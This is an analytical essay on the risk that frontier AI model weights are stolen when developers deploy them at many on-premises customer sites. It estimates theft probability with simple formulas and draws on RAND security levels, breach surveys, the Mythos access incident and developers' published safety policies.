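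How much this loss of oversight matters depends on the model and the customer. A developer has little to monitor when a hospital uses a modest model to summarize records. The loss matters much more with a model that can find flaws in software or help with biological weapons, particularly if the developer relies on filters outside the weights. For an air-gapped site, such a developer could supply a weaker model or train as much of the dangerous knowledge as possible out of the original, although that may remove the capability the customer wanted to buy.

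Somebody else can do part of the monitoring. Google already offers cleared staff to operate its air-gapped systems, and those staff could review alerts without taking any data off the site. A government could also give the job to an inspector outside the unit that uses the model. This would deal with the objection that a private company shouldn't supervise the military, but it works only if the inspector is independent and has staff who understand the model.

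A commercial customer might accept something simpler. The machine could count the requests its filter blocked in each category, sign the totals and save them to the drive that staff already use for license renewals. Security staff could check that the file contained no prompts before it left the building. If blocked requests jumped from 10 a month to 4,000, the developer would have a reason to call the customer, but would have to take the explanation largely on trust. For a secret agency, even the totals might be classified.

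## How the risk of theft grows with the number of sites

Every on-premises installation adds a copy of the weights that the developer can't watch, and a thief needs only one copy. A small risk at each site can therefore become a large risk overall. If each of 50 sites has a 0.1% chance of a theft in any year, the chance of at least one theft within three years is about 14%. If each site's annual chance is 1%, it is about 78%. Both rates are illustrative, because nobody has published enough evidence to show which is more accurate.

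### One weak copy is enough

RAND's 2024 report calls centralization critical at SL2, its level for stopping most professional hackers who look for easy targets. Centralization means keeping all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems where the developer controls and monitors access, and many other protections depend on it. A developer that sells its model for on-premises use instead spreads copies across its customers' systems, where it is less able to control and monitor access.

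RAND also warns that thieves can steal the weights from a less secure copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive. For example, guards and monitoring at the developer's data center do not protect a copy in a hospital's server room.

More sites also mean more people with access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer aggressively cuts the number of authorized people, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. If 50 customers each have four administrators who can reach the files, another 200 people have access, and the developer hired none of them. The copy-resistant software that RAND recommends at SL3 would ease this problem, but packages that customers administer generally lack it.

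### The chance of at least one theft

Let *p* be the chance that someone steals the weights from a particular site in a given year. The site gets through that year safely with a chance of 1 − *p*. If *n* sites run the model for *t* years, there are *nt* site-years, and the developer needs all of them to go well. If the sites are equally risky and independent of one another, the chance of that is (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

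1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

Fifty sites over three years make 150 site-years. If each site's annual chance of theft is *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. At *p* = 0.1%, it is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14%.

| Sites | Chance of a theft within three years, at 0.1% per site per year | The same, at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 3% | 26% |
| 50 | 14% | 78% |
| 200 | 45% | 99.8% |

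A developer can also start from the risk it is willing to accept. If it wants the chance of a theft within three years to stay below 5%, it can supply at most 17 sites at *p* = 0.1%, but only one at *p* = 1%. To supply 50 sites within the same limit, it would need to reduce *p* to about one in 2,900 a year.

Real sites won't be equally safe. If 49 sites have a yearly risk of 0.1% and the fiftieth, a small clinic with one overworked administrator, has a risk of 5%, the clinic raises the chance of at least one theft over three years from 14% to 26%. Halving the risk at all the other sites would lower that chance only to 20%, whereas bringing the clinic up to their standard would lower it to 14%. A developer with a limited security budget should therefore usually spend it on the worst site, or turn that customer down.

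The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same from year to year, although attackers are getting better tools. If *p* started at 0.1% and doubled each year, the three-year risk for 50 sites would be about 30%.

### Flaws that every site shares

Sites that run the same product are not fully independent, because a flaw in one is often present in all of them. The simple formula's estimate of the risk can therefore be too high or too low.

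The estimate is too high if each site's 0.1% already includes the risk from the shared flaw. In the extreme case, where a theft at one site always meant a theft at all the others, 50 sites would be no riskier than one, and the three-year chance of theft would be 0.3%. However the sites are linked, the chance of at least one theft can't exceed *ntp*, which is 15% here.

But a shared flaw may well come on top of the local risks from careless staff and unlocked doors. Let *q* be the yearly chance that someone finds a flaw common to every site and uses it to steal the weights from at least one of them. The developer then has to avoid both kinds of theft, so the chance of at least one becomes:

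1 − (1 − *q*)ᵗ(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

With 50 sites, three years, *p* = 0.1% and *q* = 2%, the total risk of theft is about 19%. For a single site, the shared flaw raises the risk from 0.3% to about 6%. Better locks and staff at each site can't bring the total below the roughly 6% that comes from the shared flaw. If the developer cut *p* to a tenth of its value at all 50 sites, the total would still be about 7%. After that, it would reduce the risk more by looking for flaws in its own product.

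Widely shared flaws are common in ordinary software. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws over nine years in OpenSSL, which much of the internet uses to encrypt connections. It also cites WannaCry, a malicious program that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries in 2017. Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw that WannaCry used about two months earlier, but many owners had not installed the update. Isolated sites also tend to install fixes late, although a program like WannaCry would first have to cross the air gap.

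The developer's own updates are an obvious way into air-gapped sites. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network management software from SolarWinds, an American company. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the attackers went on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the US government. A tampered model update would have the developer's valid signature, and the customer's staff would carry it across the air gap themselves. The attackers would still need a way to get the weights out, such as hiding them on the drive that staff use to carry reports back. A terabyte of weights would be hard to hide, but a smaller model or a decryption key would be easier.

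A hardware flaw that an attacker can exploit only in person raises *p* at every affected site but leaves *q* unchanged. TEE.fail, for example, affects several generations of Intel's server processors, but an attacker still has to get inside each building to use it. If all of a developer's customers have the same server, as Google requires for the connected version of Gemini, the developer can test that server thoroughly, but the discovery of one flaw may weaken every site. Using several designs would limit the damage from any one flaw, but the developer would have to secure and update each of them.

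### Why breach rates don't supply the missing number

Surveys of data breaches don't measure *p*. The British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025 found that 43% of businesses, and 74% of large ones, had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. But the most common incident by far was phishing, in which someone sends a deceptive message, and the survey counts these attacks even if they do no harm. If 74% were the yearly chance of losing a model, a developer with 50 large customers would lose about 37 copies a year.

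Verizon, an American telecommunications company, counted roughly 1,500 confirmed breaches in healthcare and 900 in finance in its 2025 report on data breaches. These counts include only cases that Verizon and its partners knew about. They don't show that a bank is a safer customer than a hospital, because they don't give the share of banks or hospitals that had a breach. American hospitals also have to report many breaches by law, which makes theirs easier to count.

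Calculating *p* requires more than an accurate breach rate, because an intruder who gets into a hospital's network still has to reach the machine that runs the model and then copy the weights in a form that works elsewhere. If 40% of sites have an intrusion each year, 5% of intruders reach the machine, and 5% of those get usable weights out, *p* is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.1%. Both 5% figures are guesses, and doubling them raises *p* to 0.4% and the three-year risk for 50 sites from 14% to 45%.

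Breach figures also leave out some thefts. Customers don't report a breach when they copy the model for their own use or when they fail to notice an intelligence agency in their network. On the other hand, most criminals who break into hospitals want a ransom or patient records, and they may ignore model weights they don't know how to sell.

The best evidence would be the number of leaks from customers' sites divided by the number of site-years. The Mistral leak counts as one, but no vendor publishes its number of site-years. One leak in 100 site-years would suggest a *p* of about 1%, and one in 1,000 would suggest about 0.1%.

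It would take many years without a theft to show that *p* is very low. If a developer ran 50 sites for three years without a theft, it could be 95% confident only that *p* was below about 2%. To show with the same confidence that *p* was below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 site-years without a theft, or 60 years at 50 sites. It would also have to be sure that it would have noticed any theft.

### How many people a short customer list can include

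Members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that they got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since.

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's credentials, and used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup, to work out where to find the model. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own. Because nobody reported a theft of the weights, the incident can't help estimate *p*.

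The Mythos leak shows how many people can have access through a short list of customers. Anthropic had offered the preview to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organizations. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, security executive David Lindner estimated that thousands of people at these organizations probably had access. He thought a leak was nearly inevitable and that each addition to the group made it more likely. The outsiders used the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor, so a list of customers doesn't include everyone with access.

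Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported in June that access was expanding to about 200 organizations, including power, healthcare and communications companies. If the new organizations averaged as many users as the earlier ones, the number of people with access would have roughly quadrupled in two months.

An on-premises customer might also have thousands of users, but most of them could only send the model questions. The risk of theft depends on the few people who can log in to the server as administrators or open the machine. Before delivery, a developer should ask each customer how many users it has, how many people have administrator or physical access, and whether either number includes contractors.

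### Customers that guard secrets better than the developer

Some customers have much better security than an AI company. Los Alamos has protected nuclear secrets for decades, while AI developers are young companies that have grown fast. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that the public first learned of Mythos because a security lapse left details about it in an open database. In October, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that AI agents had reached those systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Business systems are not the servers that hold the weights, so neither episode shows that a thief could have reached Anthropic's models. But both make it hard to assume that the developer's copy is the safest.

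This reply is flawed because the customer's copy doesn't replace the developer's. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of losing the weights from its own systems, its risk over three years is about 3%. Adding 50 customers, each with a tenth of that yearly risk, raises the three-year total to about 16%. Excellent security at customer sites makes the increase smaller, but every site still adds to the risk.

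Government sites can also have flaws that nobody has noticed. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, reported that a US official said in June that Mythos had found such flaws during an exercise in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* said it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately. The test presumably left those systems safer, since the government can now fix the flaws. But a foreign intelligence agency with a similar model could run the same kind of search without telling anyone.

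### What an air gap changes

An air gap reduces *p* by blocking remote attackers. Suppose that they account for four-fifths of a 1% yearly risk and that the air gap stops all of them. Then *p* falls to 0.2%, and the three-year risk for 50 sites falls from 78% to 26%. The remaining risk comes from insiders and the drives they carry.

For SL5, RAND calls for a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, rigorous inspection of devices, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret material. A bank that disconnects a server from the internet has met only the first of these conditions.

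RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a possible design for a building with this purpose. The design would divide the system into separate parts and connect them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. The connections between parts would follow rules that engineers had checked mathematically. RAND says developers can build such a center with proven technology, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

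These centers would suit a few government customers. As a compromise, other customers could share well-guarded sites, with several customers at each. Replacing 50 sites at *p* = 0.1% with five at the same rate would cut the three-year risk from 14% to about 1.5%. But these customers would not have the model in their own buildings, which is what many of them wanted to buy.

### When the stolen model is old or small

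The formulas count every theft equally, but a developer loses less if the stolen model is two years old or much weaker than the developer's best. If a theft would cost the developer *L*, each site adds an expected cost of about *pL* a year, as long as the total risk is fairly low. For a model whose theft would cost $100 million, this is $100,000 a year for a site at *p* = 0.1% and $1 million for a site at 1%. For an older model whose theft would cost $10 million, the same sites add only $10,000 and $100,000 a year. The developer should charge at least the expected cost of theft on top of its other costs, or turn the customer down.

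This reply is convincing where a free open-weight model is nearly as good as the closed one, because a thief would gain little from stealing the closed one. It is less convincing for customers who need the closed model's better performance, and they have the best reason to buy it.

*L* also includes only the developer's losses. If criminals use a stolen model to attack a power company, the company and its customers bear most of the losses, so a license fee that covers *pL* may still be far below the expected harm to society. For a model with dangerous skills, the developer should set the maximum number of sites based on the harm to everyone.

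The calculation also counts only the first theft. At *p* = 1%, the first site adds three percentage points to the three-year risk, but the fifty-first adds less than one, because someone has probably already stolen the model from one of the first fifty. A developer therefore has less and less reason to refuse the next customer once it has sold to many careless ones, so it should set its standards before the first sale.

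### What developers promise about copies held by others

Developers' public statements about where their model weights are held have changed as they have begun to place models at outside sites. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models outside itself and Microsoft, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Less than two years later, it delivered o3 to Los Alamos. The earlier statement described OpenAI's practice at the time, so the delivery didn't necessarily break a promise, but customers and regulators shouldn't assume such statements will stay true.

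Anthropic made a more specific commitment in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy's third safety level, ASL-3, required strong protection against most attempts to steal weights. Anthropic had to document how all relevant models would meet this standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced Claude Opus 4 as the first model released with these protections.

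The clause is useful because it doesn't let a partner's weaker security serve as an excuse, but it sets no limit on the number of sites. The standard covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not by state programs that specifically target Anthropic or by insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. When the customer administers the deployment, its own administrators have that kind of access. A developer could therefore meet a standard like this without protecting the model from the people best placed to copy it.

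Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says the company will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It now separates these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, the policy recommends that its developer make a strong argument that theft of the weights won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind, it suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

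In its safety framework, Cohere (2025) presents its lack of access to private deployments as a security feature. This lack of access also prevents Cohere from checking how well the customer protects the weights.

None of these passages sets a maximum number of outside copies or a total acceptable risk of theft. A developer could add both fairly easily. It could publish the number of sites that hold each model, the security level it requires of them, and the yearly risk of theft it assumes at each site. Outsiders could then calculate the total risk and ask whether the assumed risk was realistic. The developer might reasonably withhold the customers' names and locations, since a public list would help a thief choose the weakest site.
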